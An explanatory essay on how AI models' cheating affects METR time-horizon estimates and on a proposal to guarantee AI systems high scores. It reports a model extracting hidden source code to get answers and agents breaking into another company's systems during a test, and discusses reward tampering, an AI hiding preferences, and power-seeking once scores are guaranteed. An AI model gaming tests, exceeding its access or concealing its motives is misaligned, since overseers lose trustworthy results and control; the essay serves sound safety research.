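The standard of correctness can also change a measurement of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

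METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

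Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solving five honestly, cheating on three and failing two. The same runs give a success rate of 50% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 71% if they discard the runs with cheating. In METR's data, discarding those runs also left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain the very wide interval.

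METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. This is partly because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate isn't a pure measure of a model's preferences either. In August 2026, METR judged that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

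### Giving an AI the score it wants

If some models do want high scores, developers could give them those scores. A 2026 proposal would have developers find out which of an AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy, then satisfy them unless they catch the AI undermining their control. A wish for a high score is the leading candidate, since assigning one takes very little effort. If the AI wanted to actually be trained on a high reward, developers could compute the update and never deploy the resulting model.

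For example, suppose the office robot acts only to maximize the expected reading on its counter, and the firm will reset the counter to 0 if it catches the robot tampering. Honest cleaning gives a reading of 8 and successful tampering gives 100, so the robot will tamper if its chance of success is above 8%. Now suppose the firm promises a reading of 90 every morning unless it catches the robot tampering, plus 5 if the floor is clean. Cleaning now gives 95, so the robot will tamper only if its chance of success is above 95%. If the robot assigns a 20% chance to the firm breaking its promise and leaving the counter at 0, the threshold falls to 76%.

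The firm would give the robot its high reading, so the robot would not need to seize it. The proposal is most attractive for work that people can't easily check. A model that is mostly helpful but also motivated to get a high score has reason to make poor work look good. If the high score is already guaranteed, its motivation to help may have more influence on what it does.

One objection is that the AI might stop trying. Under the new arrangement, the robot loses only 5 points out of 95 by idling, so a robot with some other reason to save effort might well idle. Developers could try to train a satisfied AI to work hard, but the training might also make it harder to satisfy.

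Limiting how much reward an agent can want doesn't remove its incentive to tamper, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found in experiments that gave bounded rewards to reinforcement learning agents simpler than language models. In a puzzle about finding a key and opening a door, the agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when they had no way to tamper, but in only 2 of 80 when they did. In a harder puzzle, agents that could tamper failed all 20 runs. These results don't test the proposal, in which developers would supply the satisfaction without the agent having to tamper, but they do suggest that developers would have to make the honest route to satisfaction at least as easy as tampering.

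Satisfying one motive can also make a worse one dominant. Suppose an AI mostly wants high scores but has a weaker desire for power. Once its scores are guaranteed, the desire for power may account for most of what it does, although fear of losing those scores would still give it a reason to be careful. Guaranteeing its scores would not restrain an AI that was confident, rightly or wrongly, that it could take control without being stopped.

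Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, but the AI may not believe they will pay, or may hide a preference it expects them to dislike. In an early trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences. A summary of its reasoning included a denial that it secretly wanted a number to go up. One would expect that denial both from a model without that wish and from a model hiding it.
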